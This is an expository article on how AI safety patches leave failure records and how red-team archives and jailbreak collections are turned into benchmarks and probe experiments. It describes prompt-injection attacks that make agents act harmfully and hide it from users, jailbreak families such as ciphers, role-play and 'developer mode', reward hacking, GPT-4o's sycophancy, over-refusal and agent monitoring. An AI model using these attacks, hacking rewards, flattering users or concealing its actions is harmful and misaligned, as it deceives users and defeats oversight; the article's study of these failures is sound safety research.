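# Deployed safety patches as a source of failure data for research

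## What a safety patch is and what record it leaves

A safety patch is a fix that a developer applies to an AI model, or to a product built on one, to stop a misbehaviour that someone has observed in use. The fix does not have to remove the cause. Most of these systems are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and behind "agents", which write code and operate computers for a user. The misbehaviour ranges from giving instructions for a weapon to flattering a user who is about to make a bad decision.

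Safety patches tend to leave records because someone has to see an attack before a developer can block it, and someone usually saves it. One saved case (the input, the output, a label and any known context) is a failure record, and a collection that someone keeps or publishes for later use is a failure archive. Researchers, often outside the organisation that wrote the fix, turn these archives into tests, use them to study what happens inside models, and train new defences on them. How much they can learn depends on what the records contain, which varies a lot with the kind of patch.

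Many records begin with people attacking a model. Red-teaming is trying to make a model misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model answer a request that it was trained to refuse.

### The main kinds of patch

Refusal training changes the model itself. Developers collect conversations in which the model gave harmful answers and train it to prefer better ones. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had 324 crowdworkers try to make an assistant behave badly. After each turn, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. The researchers used these choices to train a second model to score replies for harmlessness, then used the scores to train the assistant. The resulting record is unusually full. It includes a transcript, the worker's rating of the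 attack's success from 0 to 4, and the size and type of the model. However, it has no shared standard of harm, because the researchers let each worker decide what "harmful" meant. It also largely reflects a few people's habits, since about 50 workers produced some 80% of the attacks.

A developer can instead leave the model unchanged and put filters around it. An input classifier checks the user's prompt, and an output classifier checks the answer while the model is still producing it. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained both on synthetic examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. A developer facing a new threat can therefore amend the list and generate new training data. A later version, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), added a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations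 (the numbers it computes while processing text) to detect a property such as harmfulness. A classifier's record is a score, a flag and the flagged exchange. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their system on live traffic throughout December 2025, it flagged 0.05% of queries. Some of those flags will have been false alarms, and the flag alone doesn't show which. Among the other 99.95%, an attack that the classifier missed leaves the same record as a harmless query.

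The quickest patch is an edit to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of what the user types. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported that in April 2026 readers found such an edit in a file OpenAI had posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. The added line instructed Codex, the company's coding agent, not to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons or pigeons unless they were relevant. The record this patch left is the line itself, without any of the answers that had provoked it. According to PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI*, people spent days guessing at the reason before the company explained it.

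Agents need a different sort of patch, because a long series of acceptable steps can add up to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a long-running model after incidents that its existing tests had not covered, built new tests from those incidents, and added a monitor that reviews the whole run. The monitor can halt a session and alert the user, who lets the work continue if the alarm was false. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company similarly extended after-the-fact monitoring to most internal use of its frontier agents. Even a very long and detailed monitoring record lacks the files, servers and network replies that the agent was responding to. OpenAI replayed some of its incidents to test the new monitor and noted that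 a rerun doesn't always go wrong in the same way, partly through chance and partly because engineers can't rebuild the environment exactly.

Repairs to training environments are a borderline case because they act on a model still in training and reach users only when that model is released. An environment is a task plus the program that scores the model's attempts at it. If the scorer has a flaw, the model may learn reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting the flaw instead of doing what the task's author intended. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a mild example in which a model used a web browser as a calculator and presented this as a search. Anthropic says it has renewed its work on fixing or removing environments that encourage misaligned behaviour. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*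 describes a two-week pause in some training in August 2026, during which the company hardened its research environments.

A repair leaves a very exact record, the change to the code. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes merged across 114 collections of environments during one training run. Some of them fixed ordinary breakage that no model had exploited, such as empty task descriptions, so the total is not a count of exploits. A better record also includes a demonstration of the flaw. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), 290 of 324 confirmed wrong solutions from one dataset come with a new test that the correct solution passes and the wrong one fails. Even then, it isn't always possible to tell whether a hack was intentional, as *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) points out, because an agent may open a file out of curiosity or a weak model may trigger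 a bug by accident. A repaired scorer may also start rejecting legitimate solutions, so *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) argues that developers must check each repair against them.

Last, a developer can withdraw a model and restore the previous one. OpenAI did this in April 2025, three days after it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. A rollback leaves two versions of a model that differ in a known set of changes, so anyone who has both could run a good experiment. However, it may leave no measurement of the failure. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the company's release checks had no test for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but later researchers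 can't use that impression as a baseline.

### Stopping a symptom and finding a cause

OpenAI patched GPT-4o twice in two days. Late on the Sunday it edited the system prompt, which softened the behaviour, and on the Monday it began the rollback, which ended it. Neither step showed why the model had changed. OpenAI suspected a combination of changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. Its published account could not confirm this because all the changes had shipped together.

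OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a rise in ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" to a reward used in training. In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, use of the word rose by 175%. A few months and several versions later, staff checked where the word appeared in the traffic and found that an optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". They then compared training outputs that contained creature words with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the creature outputs higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. The habit also spread beyond that personality, since mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it.

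OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training too early to benefit from these changes, so for that model OpenAI relied on the line in the Codex prompt. The line suppressed the habit without removing it from the model, which makes this kind of patch useful as evidence. Anyone can run the same model with and without the line (OpenAI published a way to remove it) and see what it was suppressing. More generally, a developer who wants to stop a behaviour has to describe it well enough to recognise it. People can then use that description to count instances of the behaviour, and the places where it clusters suggest where to look for the cause.

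Being able to search for the word "goblin" helps a great deal, whereas flattery has no such keyword. Saving the early cases is also somewhat urgent, because the behaviour no longer appears in traffic after a successful patch, and the records from before the fix may be the only good ones.

### From a failure to a dataset

A failure usually reaches a study in six steps: it occurs, a detector flags it, someone judges and labels it, a system logs it, the developer keeps or releases the log, and a researcher filters the available records. A detector is anything that brings the failure to someone's attention, such as a classifier, a monitor, a keyword search, a user's complaint or a human reviewer. The following case is invented, including the company and the numbers, but the data losses in it are ordinary.

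Suppose forty people get a company's chatbot to give forbidden chemical advice in one week. One of them uses a six-turn role-play. Some information is already lost, because nobody knows whether this person is a novelist, a bored student or somebody dangerous.

The company's output classifier flags nine of the forty conversations, including the role-play. The other thirty-one leave no failure record. Which conversations the classifier flags depends on what its makers thought to look for.

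A reviewer reads the final answer and marks it "chemical, severe", though a colleague might have chosen "moderate". The advice contained an error that would have ruined the procedure, but the form has no box for recording such errors.

The logging system stores the last prompt, the last answer, the label and the date. It drops the five earlier turns, the system prompt and the exact model version.

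A year later the company releases 500 of its records, after removing the chemistry and anything that might identify a user. Because of these cuts, a researcher who uses the published records to study the model's activations on this attack will be running the model on different text from what it originally processed.

Finally, a university researcher downloads the release and keeps only the English prompts that work in a single turn. This is a common choice. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 makers and users of red-teaming datasets, 19 of whom worked on single-turn attacks. The last turn of the role-play is only "And what does the professor do next?" She either discards it or sends it on its own to a newer model, gets a harmless reply about a professor, and scores it as an attack the model resisted.

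Her main result will probably be an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a stated judge decides produced the forbidden behaviour. This rate depends as much on the judge as on the attacks. For example, Cunningham and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if it met at least half as many points on a marking scheme as an unguarded model's answer did. They counted an attack as defeated if the classifier fired at any point while the model was answering, which they acknowledge may make the success rate look too low.

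If she trains a probe on the records instead, she will report an AUROC, which is the chance that the probe ranks a random jailbreak above a random case that isn't one. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC doesn't depend on how rare jailbreaks are, so it is convenient for comparing probes, but it doesn't measure how often a probe's alarms will be right in use.

### What a useful record contains

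Most of the losses in the invented case come down to missing fields. A record is worth far more to a researcher if it includes:

- the full context, meaning every turn, the system prompt and, for an agent, the tool outputs and the state of the files it was working on
- the exact model version, along with the versions of any classifiers around it
- the date, so that a reader can place the case before or after a given patch
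- which detector fired, at what threshold, and who or what assigned the label afterwards
- how much traffic the detector examined to find this case.

The last item is missing most often, and its absence does the most damage. Suppose a detector catches 90% of jailbreaks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations. If one conversation in 10,000 is a jailbreak, a million conversations yield 90 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. If one in 100 is a jailbreak, they yield 9,000 true alarms and about 990 false ones. A researcher who receives a hundred unreviewed flags, with no total, can't tell which case applies.

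Trends in reported harms are also hard to interpret. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, notes that a doubling of reported harms could result from worse systems, better reporting, better detection or twice as much use. Such trends can rarely be checked, but they can be for self-driving cars because California requires companies to report. According to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, trends inferred from a public database of AI incidents alone matched the state's data barely better than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.062, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

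Some archives do include a total. The 38,961 attacks that Ganguli and colleagues released include failed attempts, so a reader can work out how often the attackers succeeded, though not how often ordinary users meet the same behaviour. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* reports an audit in which 409 of 1,860 tasks, or 22%, had an exploitable scorer. The auditors had told the models to look for exploits, so the figure measures how many tasks a model could cheat on, not how often models cheat unprompted.

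Records from real use rarely come with anything comparable, most obviously because a record begins when a detector fires, and nobody opens a ticket for a conversation in which nothing seemed to happen. Privacy rules widen the gap. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* allows the company to keep a consumer conversation for up to two years, and the classifier's scores for up to seven, if its systems flag the conversation as a violation. A conversation that a user deletes is normally removed from storage within 30 days. For business customers who would otherwise have nothing stored, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets a 30-day limit on text from its most capable models, with exceptions for flagged material and legal duties. These protections are reasonable, but even if a company kept a count of conversations after deleting the text, nobody could go back through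 the deleted ones to see what the detector had missed.

Outsiders are in an even worse position because production data is private and, as OpenAI acknowledges, developers have better access to representative conversations than external auditors do. Publishing a total would not expose anyone's conversation, but it would reveal how heavily people use a product, which companies may have commercial reasons not to disclose.

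## How red-team archives and jailbreak collections become benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed test that people can run on new models. To turn a red-team archive into one, someone has to choose which attacks to keep, decide what counts as success, and send those attacks to models the original attackers may never have seen. These choices have a large effect on the score.

### Anthropic's 2022 archive

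When Ganguli and colleagues released their 38,961 attacks in August 2022, the most similar public dataset held about 5,000 conversations. Their workers had attacked assistants with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. Each size came in four versions. One was a plain language model, and another had a prompt containing examples of helpful and harmless conversation. A third wrote 16 replies and showed the worker only the two that a scoring model rated least harmful. The fourth was trained with reinforcement learning to write replies that the scoring model rated highly.

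Almost half of the attacks (17,739) targeted one model, the largest of the prompted ones, because the researchers needed workers' choices between its replies to train the scoring model. The versions trained with reinforcement learning were harder to attack the larger they were, while the other three kinds showed no clear trend with size. The 16-reply version was the hardest to attack at every size, though the researchers thought it tended to resist attacks by being evasive.

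The workers rated about 35% of their own attacks as successful. Three reviewers then rated each of 1,000 transcripts. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa (where 1 is perfect), was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 after the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. A test built from the archive's "successful" attacks therefore relies on judgements that another rater would often have made differently.

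Ganguli and colleagues suggested that others could use their red-team data to study what successful attacks look like, automate red-teaming, build harmfulness classifiers and compare ways of reducing harm. Anthropic had already trained its models on part of the data, and researchers have since used similar archives to train probes and classifiers.

The archive makes a poor benchmark as it stands. The workers chose their own topics, so there is no list of behaviours on which to compare two models. Many conversations also ran to several turns, and a worker's second message responded to whatever the model had just said, so it may make no sense when sent to a different model. The workers never tried to get malicious code. The data also lacks a class of role-play attacks that Anthropic's staff had found informally, so a model could resist every attack in the archive and still be vulnerable to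 one its developer already knew about.

### Building a benchmark from a competition

A competition avoids some of these problems because the organisers define the forbidden behaviours before anyone attacks. Gray Swan AI, a company that hosts red-teaming contests, has built two benchmarks this way. Both test agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker uses text to make an agent break its rules or act against its user's wishes. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides this text in something the agent reads while working, such as an email or web page.

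*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the first contest, which ran for a month in spring 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios. In one scenario, the agent acted as a medical clerk and the attacker tried to get another patient's records. Over 62,000 attempts succeeded. Indirect attacks worked 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

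The second contest, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), covered only indirect attacks. In nearly every scenario, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, as a new requirement, leave no sign of this in its final reply to the user. For example, an agent sorting someone's inbox might mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios.

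Participants in the second contest could try an attack and read the agent's reply before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. They made 271,588 distinct attempts and submitted 67,634, of which 8,648 succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues divide successes by all attempts, so an attack that worked but that nobody submitted counts as a failure. This gives a success rate of 3.2% overall and between 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) and 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) for individual models. Dividing by submissions would give 12.8% overall.

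The 2025 contest used an automated judge, and experts from the British and American governments' AI institutes heard appeals. In the 2026 contest, a program checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action, and a language model scored the final reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as concealment. A reply had to score above 7 on every criterion. The organisers based this threshold on experience with earlier contests and didn't tune it on the new data. Most scenarios used both judges, but seven used only the program and two used only the language model.

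For the 2026 benchmark, the organisers removed duplicates by comparing hashes (short fingerprints computed from a text) among attacks on the same model and behaviour. This catches only exact copies, since changing one character changes the hash. When they later looked for near-copies, they found a group of 63 attacks, all written by one participant, that presented the task as a simulation. Together, these attacks worked on 21 behaviours and 9 models. The main text of *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* does not mention removing duplicates.

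In 2025 the organisers then filtered the successful attacks with a stricter language-model judge and kept up to five for each pairing of a model with a behaviour. This gave 4,700 attacks out of a possible 4,840, so almost every pairing had enough to reach the cap. In 2026 they kept up to nine per pairing but got 2,679 of a possible 4,797, partly because few attacks had succeeded against the more robust models. Only 44 were against Claude Opus 4.5. The cap stops the weakest models from dominating the benchmark, but robust models can still be underrepresented.

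The 2025 benchmark then ran the saved attacks on 19 models, including two that the participants had never faced, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. Models failed on 20% to 60% of the behaviours with one attack per behaviour, and most failed on nearly all of them with ten, though only one of the ten had to work.

In the 2026 reruns, transfer (an attack on one model also working on another) depended heavily on which model the attack came from. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Many attacks also failed when the organisers repeated them on the model they had originally beaten, so a saved success does not show that an attack usually works. For the Claude and GPT models, the success rate on these repeats was at least 50%.

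Finally, the organisers decide what to publish. For 2025, they planned to release the test cases but run a private leaderboard, to discourage misuse and training on known attacks. For 2026, they published the test environments and 95 attacks on Qwen that had failed on every closed model. Partner companies received the attacks on their own models and on open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download), while the British and American institutes received everything. Other researchers can ask the organisers to run the full benchmark for them. This caution is sensible, but the 95 public attacks don't represent the rest well, because the organisers chose weak ones.

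### Testing what a jailbroken model can still do

An archive of jailbreaks can also help researchers measure the "jailbreak tax", the drop in answer quality that earlier research found jailbreaks often cause. If the tax were large, a person who got past a dangerous model's safeguards might still receive poor advice.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured how much capability Anthropic's models lose when jailbroken. They collected 28 jailbreaks from the company's bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders to report flaws), from red-teamers at the British and American government institutes, and from published research. Nineteen used ciphers to disguise the request and the answer. The other nine used methods such as role-play and prompt injection.

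The researchers applied each jailbreak to multiple-choice questions from five science benchmarks, most of them about biology. These questions stand in for harmful requests, with the advantage that their right answers are known. The researchers tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best score for each jailbreak on each benchmark, to imitate an attacker who has refined their method. This probably overestimates attackers a little, because they have no answer key for checking which way worked best.

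Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 20.4 percentage points of accuracy, or 33.1% of its normal score. Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost 7.1 points, or 7.7%. Much of the difference seems to come from how well the models could read the ciphers, since Claude Opus 4.5 could decode several that Haiku could not. Accuracy also fell more on tasks that needed more reasoning. The average loss across all models was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and 12.0% on a biology test that relies mostly on recall.

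These averages depend on which jailbreaks are in the collection. Most are ciphers, which reduce a model's capability more than the other kinds do, so a collection with more role-play would have produced smaller losses. The age of the attacks matters too. When the researchers tested the collection against Anthropic's latest classifier with 25 harmful biology requests, most of the attacks almost never got through. Some complex ciphers did, but they reduced the model's capability by about a third.

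The exception was an automated attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which got past the classifier on 92% to 100% of the requests and reduced the models' performance by less than 5%. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only 25 requests. Even so, the result supports Zhu and colleagues' advice that developers not rely on the jailbreak tax when arguing that a model is safe to release. The tax may still be substantial for longer tasks. In a preliminary test on an agent task, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by an average of 40%.

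### Attacks chosen because they beat particular models

Both of Gray Swan's benchmarks contain only attacks that succeeded against at least one of the models in the contest, which makes it hard to compare those models with later ones. In the 2026 reruns, 45% of the attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against the newer Gemini 3 Pro. However, up to 369 of the 2,679 attacks were included because they had already succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none were included for succeeding against Gemini 3 Pro.

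Even if all 369 attacks worked again on the older model and were removed, it would still fall to about 36% of the rest, and the newer model to at most 19%. So Gemini 3 Pro does seem better at resisting these attacks. But nobody in the contest spent two weeks trying to break it, so the 16% is not a good estimate of how often attacks would succeed if they had.

The filter can also change how the models rank. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the weakest in the live contest by a wide margin, but Qwen3 VL 235B and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier did worse in the reruns. Dziemian and colleagues point out that attacks on weaker models dominate the benchmark. A robust new model can therefore score very well mostly by resisting attacks that its robust predecessors already resisted.

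### Merged collections and repeated prompts

Other researchers build large datasets by merging existing ones. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) present JailbreakDB in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"). The dataset combines 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources with 1,094,122 harmless prompts from 14 sources. Each jailbreak entry pairs a system prompt with a user prompt.

Such a collection can have far more entries than different attacks, since one template combined with 100 forbidden requests makes 100 entries. Repetition can start in the original archive. Some of the workers recruited by Ganguli and colleagues, who were paid by the task, reused a single template to ask for one insult after another. Merging collections can add more duplicates. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) lists the reuse of earlier datasets among the common ways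 of building a new one, so a popular prompt may arrive through several sources.

Near-identical prompts can distort results in two ways. If 400 of 1,000 test prompts are variants of one template, a developer who blocks that template can improve the score by up to 40 percentage points by fixing one weakness. And if a researcher splits a merged collection at random into training and test data, copies of the same attack may end up in both. A classifier then gets credit for recognising attacks that were in its training data. JailbreakDB records where its prompts came from, so researchers can keep whole sources out of training, but they should first search for near-copies across the sources.

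Merging the prompts doesn't make their original success rates comparable. When Hong and colleagues judged the same outputs again, the measured success rate changed depending on how they described the harmful behaviour to the judge.

### The MLCommons resilience gap

The MLCommons benchmark, published in 2026 by an industry consortium, starts from plain harmful requests and adds known attacks to them. Its main measure is the resilience gap, the share of safe answers to the plain requests minus the share of safe answers to the same requests under attack. A positive gap means the attacks made the model less safe.

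Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight models with 264 requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm. They ran twelve attacks and dropped one from the results because the automated judge couldn't handle it. On average, 88.92% of answers were safe without an attack and 81.35% with one, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The largest gap was for violent crimes, where unsafe answers rose from 1.56% to 16.67%. Models had refused these requests most reliably without an attack, so attacks had the most refusals to undo.

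The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points. Among the five larger ones, GPT-OSS 120B had a gap of only 3.3 points, and Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe answers when someone was trying to jailbreak them.

Maple and colleagues offer several possible explanations and say that their results can't distinguish between them:

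- The model is genuinely robust.
- The model fails to understand the disguised request, and so gives a harmless answer.
- The model recognises the form of a jailbreak and refuses whatever is inside it, even if the content is innocent.
- The judge fails to decode a disguised answer and marks it as safe.
- The settings used to generate the answers affect the result.

There is good evidence that the second explanation, incomprehension, applies to some models. Hong and colleagues also found that attack success can be low because a model fails to carry out the disguised request. This kind of safety could disappear when a developer releases a more capable model, since Claude Opus 4.5 read ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. However, all three negative gaps belong to models in the larger group, which is some evidence against incomprehension as the main explanation here.

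Applying the same attacks to harmless questions, much as Zhu and colleagues did, could separate the first three explanations. A model that can't decode the disguise would get those questions wrong, and one that reacts to the disguise itself would refuse them. A robust model would answer the harmless questions and still refuse the harmful ones.

The judge's errors are harder to deal with. On 859 human-labelled responses, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. At that false-alarm rate, even a perfectly safe model would have scored 37.9% unsafe on the benchmark, yet the average under attack was 18.65%. The judge must have had a lower false-alarm rate on the benchmark, perhaps because more of the responses were plain refusals, which are easy to recognise. Researchers therefore can't simply use the published error rates to correct the results, and a gap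 of a few points in either direction could come from the judge.

The choice of requests and attacks also affects the gap. The team ran about 12,000 public prompts through 12 models and kept those that drew an unsafe answer from at least two. It favoured prompts that most models had handled safely, and reviewers made the final selection. A prompt that only just qualified had drawn unsafe answers from 2 of the 12 models, or 17%, so the benchmark's 11.08% rate of unsafe answers without an attack partly reflects this rule. It doesn't measure how often the models give unsafe answers in ordinary use.

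The team chose each attack's settings by trying variants on three models and keeping those that succeeded most often. Two of the three were small, which may have helped the attacks work on the small models in the benchmark. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, was also among the eight models tested, and the team had used it to write the prompts for one attack. They noticed the overlap only after running the tests. They acknowledge that it may have made Qwen's gap too large, but calculate that leaving out the affected attack would not change Qwen's grade.

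### Training against known attacks

Once attacks are public, developers can train models to refuse them, and a benchmark built from them then starts to measure how well a model recognises old attacks. Some of this is desirable, since a safety patch is supposed to stop the attacks that prompted it, but the improved score is misleading when people take it as evidence about attacks that nobody has tried yet. A model that has learned to refuse anything resembling a jailbreak may also refuse harmless requests, and a benchmark that contains only harmful requests will not detect this. Maple and colleagues recommend reading resilience scores alongside capability scores, because a system that does nothing would be perfectly safe.

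For this reason, MLCommons does not reveal which attacks it used, and lets only authorised auditors and researchers see the prompts and responses. It has also held back each model's results for individual kinds of harm until it can report them with proper margins of error. Outsiders therefore cannot check as much, including whether the eleven attacks are a fair sample of known attacks.

Secrecy is less effective when the organisers share attacks with the companies whose models they test. The organisers of the 2026 competition did this so that companies could make their models more robust. If a company uses the attacks this way, the old benchmark is no longer an independent test of its next model. Dziemian and colleagues hope to hold new competitions every quarter, with new scenarios and current models.

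## What archived attacks have taught about model internals

A benchmark can show that an attack works, but not why. To study why, researchers run archived attacks through open-weight models, where they can record and change the activations. One of their main questions has been whether different jailbreaks work in the same way. If they do, one defence might stop most of them, including some nobody has written yet.

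### How an archive becomes an experiment

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per list. Researchers often keep only the list for the last token of the prompt, because by then the model has combined information from the whole prompt and is about to start its answer.

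Researchers then need two groups of prompts to compare. These might be the same harmful requests with and without a jailbreak, jailbreaks that succeeded and jailbreaks that failed, or harmful requests and harmless ones. In the simplest comparison, researchers subtract one group's average activations from the other's to get a vector whose direction shows how the model's internal state differs between the groups. They can also train a probe to tell the groups apart.

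Both methods can find a difference that has no effect on what the model does. Researchers test for cause by steering, which means adding the vector to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model writes its answer, and checking whether the behaviour changes. Steering needs a control, such as a random vector of the same size, because any large disturbance can ruin an answer, and a ruined answer doesn't count as a successful attack.

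### Two studies from 2024

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) compared harmful requests with and without a jailbreak, using 25 types of jailbreak, 352 requests and four chat models (Vicuna 7B and 13B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B). For each type that worked well, they averaged the change it caused in activations at the model's middle layer, which gave one vector per type.

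They then repeated 20 successful attacks of each type while subtracting the vectors. On Vicuna 13B, between 0% and 13% of the attacks still succeeded, depending on the vector, averaged over all types. With a random vector, 66% did. GCG attacks add a string of characters that looks like nonsense to a person. The GCG vector stopped every attack in the test on the three models for which the researchers built one, even though most of those attacks were readable text.

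The vectors could also cause failures. When Ball and colleagues added them to Vicuna 13B's activations while it processed plain harmful requests, the model complied with 34% to 83% of the requests, compared with 3% when they added a random vector. They concluded that the jailbreaks share a component.

The vectors also pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because each vector is the average for one type of jailbreak minus the same average for the plain requests. If the averages had equal sizes and unrelated directions, the vectors would still have a cosine similarity of 0.5.

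The steering results don't have this problem because they measure behaviour. However, the shared component may be fairly simple. Subtracting any of these vectors moves the model towards the state produced by a plain harmful request, which it usually refuses.

Ball and colleagues also tested whether jailbreaks make a request register as less harmful inside the model. They built a harmfulness vector from harmful requests and harmless rewrites of them. Most of the effective jailbreaks lowered the similarity between this vector and the activations at the end of the prompt. But the size of the drop did not predict how well a jailbreak worked. One role-play attack succeeded 97% of the time on Qwen but caused a fairly small drop. The researchers describe this evidence as correlational and think there may be other mechanisms.

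Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reached a different conclusion by comparing successful jailbreaks with failed ones. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and tested the prompts on five open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They report 10,800 attempts, although 35 times 300 is 10,500. An automated judge decided which attempts had succeeded, and they trained probes to predict its decisions from the prompt alone.

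When the training and test prompts came from the same methods, the probes were over 80% accurate on three models and at least 70% accurate on the other two. The researchers then took the ten most successful methods and left one at a time out of training. On the missing method, accuracy was often worse than guessing, and the average for a model was typically below 70%. Transfer was consistently better on Ministral 8B, which Kirch and colleagues describe as having had no safety training.

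They also used the probes for steering, adjusting the activations until a probe predicted success. In the best case, this nearly doubled the attack success rate. Steering towards predicted failure made the models comply less often, and the best version did better than a short round of safety training on the same data. The best results came from probes that could learn non-linear patterns. So the probes had detected something that affects behaviour, even though it didn't carry over well from one kind of attack to another.

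A probe could predict an attack's success fairly well just by identifying which method produced the prompt, because some methods work far more often than others. On Ministral, the best method succeeded over 90% of the time, while the median was 26%. This shortcut would not help with a method absent from the probe's training data. Balancing successes and failures within each method would remove the shortcut. However, transfer was best on Ministral, where the shortcut should have been most useful in training, so it probably doesn't fully explain the prediction results.

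Successful attacks were also scarce on some models. The best method against Llama 3.2 3B worked on 14% of the 300 requests, or about 42, which is a small sample for testing a probe.

### Does the choice of attacks explain the disagreement?

The choice of attacks may explain some of the difference between the two studies' results. Kirch and colleagues included attacks that fill the prompt with examples of a model complying. Ball and colleagues left out multi-turn attacks and two kinds of encoding, and they acknowledge that other types of attack may work differently. But both teams drew on an earlier collection by Wei and colleagues, and several of the most effective attacks appear in both studies. These include a fictional amoral adviser, an imaginary developer mode and an instruction to begin the answer with a set phrase.

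The difference between their questions probably matters more. Ball and colleagues asked what changes when someone adds a jailbreak to a request, and Kirch and colleagues asked what separates the jailbreaks that work from those that don't. Both answers could be right, because adding or subtracting a vector that pushes a model towards refusing can change the outcome of almost any attack, but the vector may not help predict which attacks would have succeeded.

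The models differed too. Most of the jailbreaks that Ball and colleagues selected worked more than 65% of the time on Vicuna 13B, whereas the median success rates in the later study ranged from 2% to 26%. Transfer was best on the model that was easiest to jailbreak. Perhaps models with little safety training can fail in one simple way, while better-defended models have to be beaten in several. Running both methods on the same models and attacks would test this guess. A universal mechanism also remains possible, because Kirch and colleagues rule out only one simple enough for their probes to detect.

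Later, less direct evidence comes from *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025), which studied 20 open-weight models. It found that a jailbreak was more likely to transfer from one model to another when it was strong against the first and the two models represented text in similar ways. This suggests that jailbreaks exploit something the models have in common, but it doesn't settle whether there is one mechanism, since models could share several.

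*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) found that jailbreaks and harmless prompts become easy to separate in a model's early layers, and interprets this as an early sign of adversarial intent. However, its training and test jailbreaks came from the same public collection, and it leaves other attack families to future work. Early layers also carry a lot of information about wording, so the classifier may have recognised how these jailbreaks are written rather than their intent.

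### When wording stands in for harm

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested how much probes rely on wording. They trained probes on public datasets of harmful and harmless requests to tell the two apart. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets.

Performance fell sharply on other datasets. One probe on Llama 3.1 70B was trained on a set of forbidden questions and a set of ordinary instructions. It was 99.4% accurate on similar prompts and 94.6% accurate on a different harmless set. But it recognised only 0.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 0.4% of those in AdvBench, two widely used collections. It labelled nearly everything in these other datasets harmless. One possible reason is that it had learned to tell questions from instructions, since many of the harmful requests in AdvBench are instructions.

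Wang and colleagues then ran several tests to find out what the probes had learned:

- They trained a simple classifier that only counts words and short phrases. It was 84% to 100% accurate on the original datasets, and usually above 95%, without looking inside a model at all.
- They had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request with something innocent and keep the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still labelled 63% to 92% of these requests harmful.
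- They had GPT-4o rephrase the innocent requests from two of the datasets. Accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%, although the meaning had not changed.
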